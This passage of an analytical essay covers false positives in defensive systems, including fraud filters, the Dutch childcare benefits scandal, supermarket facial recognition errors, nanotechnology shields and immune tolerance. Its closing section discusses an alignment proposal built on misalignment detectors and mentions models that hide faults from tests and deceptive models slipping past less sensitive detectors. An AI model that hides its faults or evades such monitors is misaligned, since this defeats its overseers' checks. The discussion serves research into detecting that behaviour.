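A second method is to let some flagged cases through and see what happens. The bank could accept a random 2% of the payments under 50 dollars that it would otherwise block. If there are 5,000 such payments a month, it accepts 100. If 40 turn out to be fraudulent and average 30 dollars each, the experiment costs 1,200 dollars, which the bank, not the cardholders, should pay. The result applies only to small payments, and some frauds take weeks to surface. An air-defence battery can't use this method on aircraft flagged as attacking.

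Operators can also test for errors by planting harmless cases. A bank's employees could make unusual but genuine purchases abroad and count how many the bank refuses. Planted cases can test people as well as software. A shop could send its staff a test alert about somebody who isn't there and see whether they mistake a volunteer posing as a customer for that person. However, planted cases measure only the kinds of error that somebody thought to test.

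Surveys can find wrongly treated customers who never complained. The bank would have to survey a random sample of all its customers, because those who contact it aren't typical. But people can't report a response they never noticed, and some thieves will claim they were innocent.

### Autoantibodies as an early warning

Lupus is an autoimmune disease that can affect almost any organ. People with lupus have autoantibodies, antibodies that bind to the body's own components. *60 kD Ro and nRNP A Frequently Initiate Human Lupus Autoimmunity* examined blood samples from 129 patients in a military population and found that 114 (88%) had autoantibodies before diagnosis. Antibodies against one protein, 60 kD Ro, appeared on average about three and a half years before diagnosis.

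A disease can begin long before it is diagnosed, so antibodies found before diagnosis might still have appeared after the disease began. Eriksson, Kokkonen and colleagues (2011), in *Autoantibodies predate the onset of systemic lupus erythematosus in northern Sweden*, used the date of the first symptoms instead. They compared 38 patients who had given blood before that date with 152 other people, and again found that autoantibodies appeared before the symptoms.

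A positive test for antibodies against parts of the cell nucleus is a poor reason to begin treatment for lupus. *Autoantigen Microarray for High-throughput Autoantibody Profiling in Systemic Lupus Erythematosus* reports that over 90% of lupus patients test positive, but so does about 20% of the general population. If one person in 1,000 had lupus, someone who tested positive would have less than a 0.5% chance of having it. That may justify another test or a check-up, but not drugs that suppress the immune system.

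A few more successful complaints than usual, or reviewers who keep overruling the detector about one group of people, can be early signs of trouble in a defence. Most such signs will have an innocent explanation, so they justify examining a random sample of that group's cases rather than switching the defence off. Examining a sample takes little effort compared with dealing with a problem discovered years later.

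### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. The government pays part of the cost of childcare, from a third for high-income families to 96% for some low-income families. It pays in advance, and parents later return any excess.

Advance payment makes the benefit easy to abuse. *Belastingdienst/Toeslagen De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), describes a criminal group that brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and claimed benefits in their names. The tax office had been focusing more on fraud since 2011, partly because of political decisions, and this case reinforced the trend.

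In 2013, the tax office introduced a risk model trained on examples of correct and incorrect applications. It used several dozen indicators, such as the distance between a family's home and the childcare centre, to give each application a score between 0 and 1. Each month, officials checked the 100 highest-scoring applications. They could delay the payment and ask the parents for documents, but they couldn't see why an application had scored highly. The head of the benefits department said the aim was to spare parents large repayments by catching mistakes early.

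One of the indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The tax office removed it in October 2018, after finding that it no longer helped to predict errors. The regulator judged its use discriminatory. The regulator also found that the model counted Dutch citizens with a second nationality as Dutch, although news reports often say that the tax office treated dual nationality as a risk factor. The tax office used nationality separately when it looked for organised fraud. In two investigations, it requested a list of all applicants with a particular nationality.

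The worst harm came from what happened after selection. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that a missing signature or a late payment of the parents' own contribution was enough for the tax office to reclaim everything a family had received, often tens of thousands of euros. Officials could label parents as fraudsters however small the mistake. If those parents owed more than 3,000 euros, the tax office automatically added a label of "deliberate intent or gross negligence", which barred them from repaying in instalments, and some families lost their homes.

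The model therefore contributed to the scandal but probably didn't cause most of it. At 100 applications a month, it would have selected about 7,200 in six years, far fewer than the number of parents affected. The number may have been higher in some months, because the tax office also said that officials in principle checked every application scoring above 0.8. But even a perfect model would have sent some parents with a missing signature to officials who could demand all the money back. According to btw.media, a 2024 parliamentary inquiry blamed a combination of political pressure, rigid laws, officials who treated signals as grounds for suspicion, and courts that upheld the results.

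### Why it lasted for years

Parents who asked what was wrong with their applications often got no answer, so they couldn't correct any mistake or show that there wasn't one. Amnesty International also reports that the tax office had to recover enough money from supposed fraudsters to pay for its fraud detection, which gave it a reason not to look for its own errors.

The courts didn't correct the wrongful accusations either. According to DutchNews.nl's *Highest Dutch court accused of 'discrimination' after childcare benefits scandal* (2021), the Council of State upheld rulings against the victims, so a tax official who counted successful appeals would have concluded that the accusations were mostly right.

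Early signs appeared in 2017, when the National Ombudsman concluded that the tax office had been disproportionately harsh to 232 families, and two people told the data protection authority that the tax office might be selecting parents by nationality. The tax office replied that it didn't use nationality this way and had no data on second nationalities. It admitted only in April 2019 that this answer was wrong or incomplete. "We were misled several times," the data protection authority's chairman said, according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020). An employee had deleted the results of searches by nationality, citing privacy rules, so investigators couldn't establish how often the tax office had run them.

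The scandal became public in 2018 and brought down the government in January 2021. DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reports that the parliamentary inquiry warned the same thing could happen again.

### Compensating the wrong people

In 2021, the government offered victims a fixed sum of 30,000 euros, or more if they had lost more. By June, 42,000 parents had come forward and 19,000 had received the money.

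The scheme then made the opposite error. In June 2026, the newspaper NRC reported that the finance ministry had compensated at least 20,000 parents who were not victims, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). NRC relied on seven people closely involved in the process and on internal emails and memos. At 30,000 euros or more each, the payments would total at least 600 million euros. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) adds that the parents won't have to repay the money, and that senior officials and politicians ignored internal warnings, which contributed to delays for the real victims. A court found that one family, which had received nearly 700,000 euros, was not a victim, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Gezin dat helemaal geen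 slachtoffer toeslagenschandaal was kreeg toch 7 ton* (2026).

The government now wants to wind down the support. Curaçao Chronicle's *Curaçao Victims of Dutch Childcare Benefits Scandal Face 2027 Deadline* reports that a bill proposed in October 2026 would give victims in the Dutch Caribbean until 1 September 2027 to apply for additional help.

Paying some people who weren't victims can still be reasonable. Suppose that refusing a real victim does twice as much harm as wrongly paying 30,000 euros. Under the cost rule for responses, the ministry should then pay whenever the chance that a claim is genuine exceeds one third. If each wrong payment also makes real victims wait longer, it does more harm than the lost money alone, and the threshold should be higher. The ministry could have paid a smaller emergency sum on weak evidence and examined larger claims more carefully.

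### Removed from a supermarket

On 27 January 2026, staff at a Sainsbury's supermarket in south London told a customer, Warren Rajah, to leave and took away his shopping. The shop uses Facewatch, a system that compares customers' faces with a database of recorded offenders and alerts staff to matches. The Independent's *Sainsbury's shopper felt like a 'criminal' after facial recognition error* reports that the alert was for another man in the shop and that staff approached Rajah by mistake.

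Staff pointed Rajah to a poster about face recognition instead of explaining. He had to send Facewatch a copy of his passport and a photograph before it would confirm that he wasn't in its database. According to Pavlyuk's *Sainsbury's ejects man misidentified as offender*, Facewatch said the law required it to check his identity. Facewatch then referred him back to Sainsbury's, which apologised and offered him a £75 voucher.

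Sainsbury's said the technology wasn't at fault and that this was the first time a manager had approached the wrong person. It promised extra training for the shop's managers. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection in Britain, said retailers should carefully consider the risk of misidentification and have robust procedures for keeping personal information accurate.

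Similar cases followed. Retail Gazette's *Sainsbury's pauses AI facial recognition cameras after shopper wrongly ejected* reports that staff at a south London shop removed a customer named Arnold that August, and that Sainsbury's then paused the system. Tech Times UK's *Terminal Cancer Patient Wrongly Banned From Sainsbury's Over Facial Recognition Blunder* (2026) describes two more cases. Staff told Oleh Sinkevych to leave a shop on 24 October. On 7 November, staff removed Monia Indge, who has terminal cancer, and told her she was banned for life. Sainsbury's apologised to Indge ten days later. Facewatch said that in both cases its system had correctly flagged the people it was looking for, but the human check had failed.

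If the companies are right, a count of false alerts would include none of these errors. Sainsbury's advertises 99.98% accuracy for the system, but that figure doesn't measure how often staff approach the wrong customer after a correct alert. As at Kenwood High School, the response went wrong after the software had issued its alert. We can't calculate an error rate from these cases because they are only the ones that reached the press. Sainsbury's could count every removal and check camera footage for a random sample to see whether the person removed was the person in the alert.

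### What successful appeals can't measure

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives users of online platforms a right to challenge decisions such as account suspensions. Platforms must accept complaints free of charge for at least six months after the decision, and they can't leave the handling of those complaints entirely to software. They must also publish how many complaints they received and how often they reversed the original decision. The smallest companies are exempt from these rules.

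The share of appeals that succeed can be very different from a platform's error rate. Suppose three platforms each suspend 100,000 accounts, 10,000 of them wrongly, so each has an error rate of 10%. On each platform, 2,000 of the wrongly suspended users appeal.

| Platform | Appeals from users it rightly suspended | Wrongful suspensions reversed on appeal | Rightful suspensions reversed on appeal | Share of all appeals reversed |
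|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewers, few guilty users appeal | 1,800 | 1,800 | 90 | 50% |
| Careful reviewers, many guilty users appeal | 18,000 | 1,800 | 900 | 14% |
| Reviewers who usually confirm the first decision | 1,800 | 200 | 18 | 6% |

The platform with the worst reviewers has the lowest share of reversals. On all three platforms, 8,000 wrongly suspended users never appeal, so appeal statistics don't include them. A platform could reduce its reversals further by hiding the complaint form. The share is still useful for comparing similar cases, since a sudden rise for one rule or language suggests that something has changed. Estimating the error rate, however, requires a random sample of suspensions.

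### What a working remedy needs

People can't challenge a response they don't know about, so the operator has to tell them what it did, whom to contact, and why it acted, in enough detail for them to answer. For example, if a parent's application is incorrect because the childcare contract lacks a signature, the operator has to say so, or the parent will have to guess what to fix.

Whoever hears the challenge must be able and willing to reverse the decision. Facewatch could tell Rajah that he wasn't in its database, but the decision to remove him belonged to Sainsbury's. Under the ICO's guidance in *Facial Recognition Technology (FRT) and surveillance*, human input must be active and meaningfully influence the outcome. This is necessary but not sufficient, because the supermarket staff were actively involved and caused the error themselves. The reviewer should therefore be someone who did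 not make the original decision.

The more serious the harm, the faster the review has to be. A week's wait may be tolerable for someone locked out of a gaming account, but not for someone who can't pay the rent. Backlogs also grow quickly. If 120 people appeal each day and reviewers can handle 100 cases, 600 people will be waiting after a month, and a new case will take six days to reach a reviewer. Reviewers can do the most good by starting with people who are suffering serious harm and are likely to be innocent, instead of taking cases in order of arrival.

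Reversing the decision isn't enough if copies of the accusation remain elsewhere. The Dutch tax office kept a blacklist of 270,000 possible fraudsters, including some of the parents in the benefits scandal, and the regulator fined the finance ministry 3.7 million euros for it (DutchNews.nl, *Tax office fined €3.7m for breaking privacy law with fraud suspect blacklist*, 2022). Corrected errors can also recur. In Britain, the ICO (2024) reprimanded West Midlands Police for repeatedly merging the records of two people with the same name and date of birth, one of whom was a suspect. An operator needs a list of everyone who received a record, so it can send them the correction, and a permanent note to keep the mistake from recurring.

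Compensation repairs some of the harm and changes the operator's incentives. In Elkan's card example, wrongly refusing the camera payment costs the bank 40 dollars, and the threshold for refusing is about 4%. If the bank also had to pay the customer 200 dollars, a wrongful refusal would cost it 240 dollars and the threshold would rise to 19%. But if only one in five wrongly refused customers claimed the money, the average cost would be 80 dollars and the threshold only about 7%. Paying automatically whenever the bank finds an error would bring the incentive closer to the real harm, provided the bank still has to look for them.

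### Whether notice helps attackers

The main objection to notifying people and giving them reasons is that real attackers get the same information. A thief who learns that a bank refused a stolen card because the shop was abroad will try a local shop next. Attackers could also file appeals to find out which explanations get a decision reversed.

Attackers usually notice when a defensive system acts against them, because the payment fails or the account stops working. Withholding an explanation therefore mostly harms innocent people, who have less practice at working out what went wrong. Secrecy is more useful when the response is invisible, such as closer monitoring of an account that an intruder may have taken over. Since monitoring does an innocent user little harm, a company can reasonably delay telling them about it, as long as the delay has a fixed end and is approved by someone outside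 the investigation.

Giving people the reasons for a decision is riskier than only notifying them of it, but an operator can explain the facts of a case without revealing how the detector works. The tax office could have named the missing document without publishing the model's indicators. A fraudster might then forge the document, so officials would still need to check it with the childcare centre. The operator can also send the explanation through a channel that an attacker is unlikely to control, such as a phone number the cardholder registered years ago, and limit how often one person can appeal.

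The Digital Services Act normally requires platforms to give reasons when they remove content, but it makes an exception for deceptive, high-volume commercial content, which in practice means spam. The exception protects a filter from people who could send thousands of messages to test it. A similar exception would be much harder to justify for a decision that takes away somebody's income, because a single innocent person could lose far more without an explanation than an attacker would gain from one.

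## How far the comparison with the immune system holds

Engineered defences differ from the immune system in several ways. For example, parents whom the Dutch tax office wrongly accused could at least appeal, but a liver cell under attack from T cells can't. In 2000, people were already arguing about how much such differences matter for a hypothetical shield against microscopic machines.

### Drexler's active shield

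Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) is about nanotechnology, the building of machines from individual atoms and molecules. Drexler expected some of these machines to be replicators, which copy themselves, and feared that somebody would eventually release a dangerous kind. He proposed an "active shield" as a defence, a population of tiny machines that would destroy dangerous replicators much as white blood cells destroy bacteria.

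Drexler argued that living things prove such a defence is possible. Cells defend themselves against viruses and bodies against bacteria, and the defenders have survived a billion years of this, though Drexler admitted that failures have been common. Defenders also have prepared positions, local knowledge and stockpiled resources. The leader in nanotechnology could add a huge technical advantage, because automated engineers would do a million years of human work in one year.

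To develop the shield, engineers would pit threats and defences against each other in sealed laboratories of various sizes. They would then test the most promising shields in Earthlike environments in space.

This argument mostly concerns false negatives. The survival of animals shows that a defence can stop most invaders, but a planetary shield would also have to leave harmless life alone, such as forests and fish. A contest between threats and defences doesn't test whether it would. For the argument to succeed, the trials in space would have to include a varied sample of harmless life, and the shield would have to attack almost none of it.

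Drexler does describe a useful safeguard for a different shield, which would orbit the Earth and shoot down nuclear missiles. It would fire only at massive flights of missiles, so nobody could use it to start a war. A trigger this narrow would also prevent some false positives. *DEFEND AGAINST PHYSICAL THREATS*, from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler started, reports that in 1983 a Soviet warning system falsely detected five American missiles, and that the officer Stanislav Petrov ignored it. A shield that waited for a thousand missiles would not have fired at them. But a narrow trigger suits missile defence because a disarming first strike has to be large. It would not suit a defence against replicators, because a single one could start a disaster.

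### Joy's objection

Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, thought the shield would be as dangerous as the replicators. Joy (2000) wrote in *Why the future doesn't need us* that "nothing could prevent it from developing autoimmune problems" and attacking the biosphere. He also doubted that anyone could build shields against genetic engineering or robotics in time. He thought the only realistic alternative was relinquishment, which meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies and the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge.

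Joy gives no evidence about how likely a shield would be to attack the biosphere. A note to the passage cites the argument that no developer could ever pay for destroying the biosphere, so a developer who was legally liable for that risk should never begin. This is a reason to take even a small risk seriously, but it doesn't show that the risk is large.

If Joy means only that nobody can rule out such an attack, the same is true of every defence that can do harm. The case for relinquishment depends on a comparison of risks. Let q be the chance that replicators destroy the biosphere if there is no shield, s the share of those disasters that a shield would prevent, and r the chance that the shield itself destroys the biosphere. When the risks are small, the total risk with a shield is about

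q × (1 − s) + r

so the shield reduces the risk if r is less than q × s. Suppose q is 10% and s is 80%. The shield is then better than nothing as long as r is below 8%. If r is 3%, the total risk with the shield is 5%, and relinquishment is the better policy if it can reduce the risk to 4%. Joy therefore doesn't need to show that the shield would certainly fail, but does need to show that relinquishment would work well enough. These figures are invented, and neither Joy nor Kurzweil estimates r.

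The word "autoimmune" may also mislead. The body's adaptive immune system is prone to attacking itself largely because it generates receptors at random, and a shield wouldn't have to do that. The Foresight Institute's *Immune Machines* describes imagined medical devices that would each carry a computer and a database of a billion bytes. A shield that attacked only what matched a stored description would attack what it protects less often, but it would miss any replicator that nobody had described yet.

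Joy's objection is stronger if one error could do damage everywhere at once. All copies of a shield might share a design, so they would make the same mistake about one kind of plankton in every ocean. Defenders that could copy themselves would also pass the mistake on to each new copy.

### Kurzweil's reply

The inventor Ray Kurzweil answered Joy that October in *Promise + Peril* (2000), arguing that these technologies are inevitable and calling for ethical guidelines and oversight. In *Nanotechnology Dangers and Defenses* (2006), he accepts the autoimmunity objection that a shield could attack the world it was meant to defend, but points out that nobody would give up their immune system to avoid autoimmune disease, because they would die within weeks without it.

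This reply works only if replicators would be as constant a threat as microbes. People without an immune system die because microbes are everywhere, so for a human body q is close to 1. For runaway replicators, q is unknown. Another problem with the reply is that there are billions of human bodies but only one biosphere. When an immune system kills its owner, other people survive, and natural selection can favour those with safer immune systems. If a planetary shield destroyed the biosphere, nobody would be left to improve the design.

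Kurzweil also argues that relinquishment would require a worldwide totalitarian system and would probably fail even then. Research would continue underground, while responsible scientists would lack the tools to build defences. This is a better answer to Joy than the comparison with autoimmune disease, because it addresses how far relinquishment could lower the risk.

Kurzweil offers computer viruses as a test case. Defences against them developed piece by piece and kept the damage to a small fraction of the benefits of computers, although people once feared that viruses would destroy the networks they spread through. Kurzweil answers the objection that computer viruses rarely kill anyone by saying that this makes people more willing to release them and less serious about stopping them.

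That reply is about attackers. Antivirus software has a less reassuring record on harming the systems it is meant to protect. In 2010, a McAfee update disabled customers' computers. The customers recovered because technicians could repair the machines one at a time, which wouldn't be possible with a biosphere.

Kurzweil's own figures support Joy's position better than any argument Joy gave, because they show how difficult detection would be. In one imagined attack, replicators spread quietly around the world until they contain one in every thousand trillion (10¹⁵) carbon atoms in living matter. They then double every 100 seconds and consume the rest in about 90 minutes. Kurzweil wants a shield that can find them during the quiet phase. If it examined living matter in pieces the size of a replicator, the base rate would be about 1 in 10¹⁵, and the false-positive rate would have to be about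 that low for even half of its alarms to be right. If the shield waited for the second phase, the threat would be obvious, but there would be less than 90 minutes to confirm it and respond.

Some designs would reduce the danger. Kurzweil (2006) describes a debate with the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas, who proposed defenders that can't copy themselves. Factories would produce them only after surveillance had found a threat, so people could end a mistaken attack by stopping the factories. Kurzweil agrees that this could work at first, but expects more intelligent threats to eventually require defenders that can copy themselves.

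The Foresight Institute now proposes a shield made of parts that monitor one another, so that if one goes rogue, the others can overpower it. This helps only if the parts don't all make the same mistake. The shield would also require surveillance on a scale the institute itself calls almost unimaginable.

The most moderate position in this debate predates Joy's article. Sandberg (1997), in *Re: Hanson antiproliferation method?*, observed that natural immune systems work fairly well but have noticeable drawbacks, and concluded that active shields were feasible but unlikely to be perfect. How much imperfection is acceptable depends on who suffers from it, and the immune system is a poor guide to that question.

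### Cells and people

The body kills its own cells all the time. Killer T cells destroy cells that contain a virus, and most developing T cells die in the thymus. Nearly all of a person's cells carry the same genes, and only eggs and sperm pass those genes on, so a liver cell that dies to save the body loses no chance to pass them on itself. People aren't parts of a larger organism in this way. Each has one life, and a benefit to others doesn't compensate the person who loses it.

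The rule for choosing responses adds up harms regardless of who suffers them. This makes sense for cells, but it can justify terrible things when applied to people. In the earlier example, a crew following the rule would fire at an aircraft that was probably an airliner, because a missed attacker could kill 2,000 people. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court rejected this kind of reasoning in 2006, when it struck down a law that allowed the armed forces to shoot down a hijacked airliner to save people on the ground. The court held that the state would be treating the innocent passengers as mere objects, violating their human dignity.

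Few people would apply such an absolute rule to small harms. A bank that sometimes delays honest payments imposes a risk on all its customers, but they all benefit from the protection, and the bank can compensate those whose payments it delays. One reasonable way to combine the two principles is to use rights to exclude some responses and the cost rule to choose among the rest.

### What natural selection tolerates

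Nineteen autoimmune diseases together affect about one person in ten in the UK, according to an estimate Conrad and colleagues published in *The Lancet* in 2023, based on the health records of 22 million people. The figure was about 13% for women and 7% for men. Lower estimates, such as the 1% mentioned earlier, may count fewer diseases.

Immune systems can fail this often and still be an evolutionary success because natural selection favours whatever leaves more surviving descendants. A disease makes little difference to that number if it begins after people have had their children, or if it causes pain without preventing them from having any. Infections used to kill many children, so a more aggressive immune system could be an advantage even if it caused illness later.

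Engineers who copy the immune system's balance between missing threats and attacking the body's own tissue may therefore copy priorities that nobody would choose. A fraud filter that seriously harmed one customer in ten would be unacceptable, however many thefts it prevented. So would one that harmed nearly twice as many women as men, as autoimmune disease does.

The immune system has also had far longer to improve. Immune systems with randomly generated receptors are about 500 million years old, and over many millions of generations, animals whose immune systems made the most harmful errors tended to leave fewer descendants. A safety filter may go through a few versions a year, and its developer learns about only some of its mistakes. So the fact that an immune mechanism has survived this long is weak evidence that a software copy will work when a company first installs it.

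Unlike evolution, engineers can test a change on recorded cases before it hurts anyone, and they can undo it the next day. But they tend to install identical copies of a system. Immune systems vary from person to person, so one fault rarely affects everybody, whereas CrowdStrike's faulty update crashed millions of computers running the same software.

### Who counts as self

A kidney cell is part of the body whatever anyone thinks, although the biological boundary isn't perfectly sharp, since the body also tolerates gut bacteria and a fetus. By contrast, companies and governments decide whom their defences protect. A border agency might protect only citizens, or also visitors and people seeking asylum.

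Deciding who counts as protected affects the measured error rate. Suppose a platform wrongly bans 1,000 people, 400 of whom never verified their identity. If the platform decides that it protects only verified users, its count of wrongful bans falls from 1,000 to 600, even though it hasn't treated anyone better. Auditors therefore need to check who has been excluded from the protected population, as well as how often the defence harms those who remain.

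In ancient Rome, long before "immunity" became a medical term, it was a political one that meant exemption from public duties. The Italian philosopher Roberto Esposito starts from this meaning in *Immunitas* (2002) and contrasts immunity with community, whose members owe one another something. He argues that every society needs some protection from the demands and dangers of common life, but that too much protection destroys the life it was meant to preserve.

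The French philosopher Jacques Derrida used "autoimmunity" to describe democracies that damage themselves in self-defence. One example in *Rogues* (2003) is Algeria, where the authorities halted an election in 1992 because they feared that an Islamist party would win and then abolish democracy.

Neither philosopher is describing a classification error. The Algerian authorities knew whose votes they were discarding, so a more accurate detector would not have helped. The Dutch benefits scandal involved both misjudgements of parents and overly harsh rules, and better classification could have prevented only the misjudgements.

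### Rival theories of tolerance

Engineers who want to copy immune tolerance also have to decide which theory of it to believe. Manjili compares three explanations of why T cells die in the thymus, and each predicts a different result if the cells escape.

| Theory | Which T cells the thymus removes | What happens if they escape |
|---|---|---|
| Self–nonself | Those that react to the body's own proteins | They can cause autoimmune disease |
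| Danger | Those that react to the body's own dendritic cells | Healthy tissues make them tolerant by giving no second signal |
| Adaptation | Defective ones that can't survive stimulation | The body has a shortage of working T cells |

The evidence doesn't clearly favour any of these theories. In a mouse experiment that Manjili cites, self-reactive T cells that escaped deletion worked poorly and didn't cause autoimmunity, contrary to the self–nonself prediction. The disease that develops in people without a working AIRE gene fits that prediction better. Manjili argues that AIRE is also active outside the thymus and affects other signals, so its loss may cause disease in some other way. Danger theory doesn't easily explain the healthy thymus, where dendritic cells carry the molecules for the second signal even though nothing is damaged.

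In 2013, the philosopher Thomas Pradeu and the immunologists Sébastien Jaeger and Eric Vivier proposed a fourth theory, the discontinuity theory, in which the immune system responds to sudden changes in the molecules it encounters and becomes tolerant of molecules that stay constant or change slowly. This could explain why the body tolerates its resident bacteria and why slow-growing tumours can escape attack. However, the theory's predictions remain vague unless someone specifies how fast a change has to be to trigger a response.

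These theories suggest different designs. The self–nonself theory suggests testing detectors on harmless examples, danger theory suggests measuring damage, and the adaptation model suggests discarding detectors that fail under heavy use. Discontinuity theory suggests flagging sudden changes. The learning detector for employees' uploads did this, but it never caught the thief who took 2% more each day.

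Engineers can measure the errors of each design themselves, so they don't have to wait for immunologists to agree. But while immunologists still disagree about whether the immune system uses a design, engineers can't cite the immune system as proof that the design works.

### The record of artificial immune systems

Sceptics argue that artificial immune systems rarely beat standard methods in fair comparisons. One example is the Artificial Immune Recognition System (AIRS), a general-purpose classifier. Early papers reported that it outperformed other methods, but they compared its results with published results that other researchers had obtained under different conditions. In 2005, Meng, van der Putten and Wang tested AIRS and other classifiers under the same conditions and found that AIRS performed about average.

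Stibor, Timmis and Eckert the same year tested a version of negative selection for numerical data, which its designers had hoped would avoid the scaling problems of the original. Its detection rate on a standard collection of network connections wasn't competitive with those of statistical anomaly detectors. That collection has well-known flaws, including many duplicate records, so the result isn't decisive. The Dendritic Cell Algorithm raised fewer false alarms than one established method, but its classification step is only a linear rule.

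Defenders reply that these systems are valuable for their architecture, which combines testing, confirmation, restraint and memory. LISYS partly supports this, since its activation threshold and human confirmation both cut false alarms substantially. But any detector could use a threshold and a human reviewer. A fair test would run an immune-inspired detector and a standard one, each with and without the same architecture. If the architecture helped both equally, engineers could keep it and use whichever detector was more accurate.

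### What immunology adds

Many of the ideas in this field are older than the immunology that resembles them. In 1933, the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson showed how to set an acceptable false-positive rate and then find the test that misses the fewest real cases. Air forces used IFF in the Second World War, three decades before Kiessling came across natural killer cells. *Engines of Creation* itself recommends design diversity, an engineering method in which several programmers independently write the same program and the versions vote on each answer. Calculations using base rates and the consequences of errors don't depend on immunology either.

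Immunology has still supplied useful ideas, such as having each computer rearrange its data differently so that different computers miss different threats. It also offers evidence about what happens when a layered defence loses a layer. Biologists have removed regulatory T cells and the AIRE gene from mice. In the melanoma trial, blocking two restraints at once harmed a larger share of patients than the sum of the shares harmed by blocking each one alone.

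The same thing could happen in software. Suppose a detector raises 1,000 false alarms a day, and each of two independent safeguards stops 95% of them. With both working, two or three false alarms a day lead to a response. With one switched off, 50 do, which may seem tolerable. With both off, all 1,000 do. A company that only tests switching off one safeguard at a time would greatly underestimate the harm from losing both, so it should also test switching off both, on a copy of the system where no one can get hurt.

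### Immunology and AI alignment

Some researchers want to use these ideas in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. In *Towards Integrated Alignment*, Reis and La Cava (2025) draw on immunology and cybersecurity to argue that developers should combine tests of a model's behaviour with examination of its internal workings. As their version of negative selection, they propose turning down misalignment detectors that raise too many false alarms, because people stop paying attention when false alarms are constant.

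They also recommend checking a model with different methods from those used to train it, because training a model to pass one kind of test may hide its faults from that test without removing them. They compare this to a cleaner who turns on a ceiling light, removes the insects still in view and misses those that have run under the sofa, so that an inspector who relies on the same light finds the room clean.

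Reis and La Cava acknowledge that the fields don't correspond exactly, and some of their comparisons are loose. They compare selection in the thymus to red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. But the thymus tests T cells on fragments of the body's own proteins, whereas red teaming mostly tests a system on threats. A developer who relied on red teaming alone could miss a serious false-positive problem.

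The proposal contains no experiments. Reis and La Cava cite an audit in which one team found a model's hidden objectives by examining both its behaviour and its internals. The audit supports using varied methods, which engineers already recommended, but it doesn't test whether immunology improves those methods. Reis and La Cava also warn that running more detectors can produce more false positives. Making the detectors less sensitive would reduce those errors but make it easier for a deceptive model to escape detection.

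Negative selection in a defensive AI system also needs a definition of self. The body's proteins already exist when the thymus tests T cells against them, but developers have to decide which behaviour counts as aligned before they can call an alarm false. If they include a harmful habit among the acceptable examples, negative selection will remove the detectors that could have caught it.
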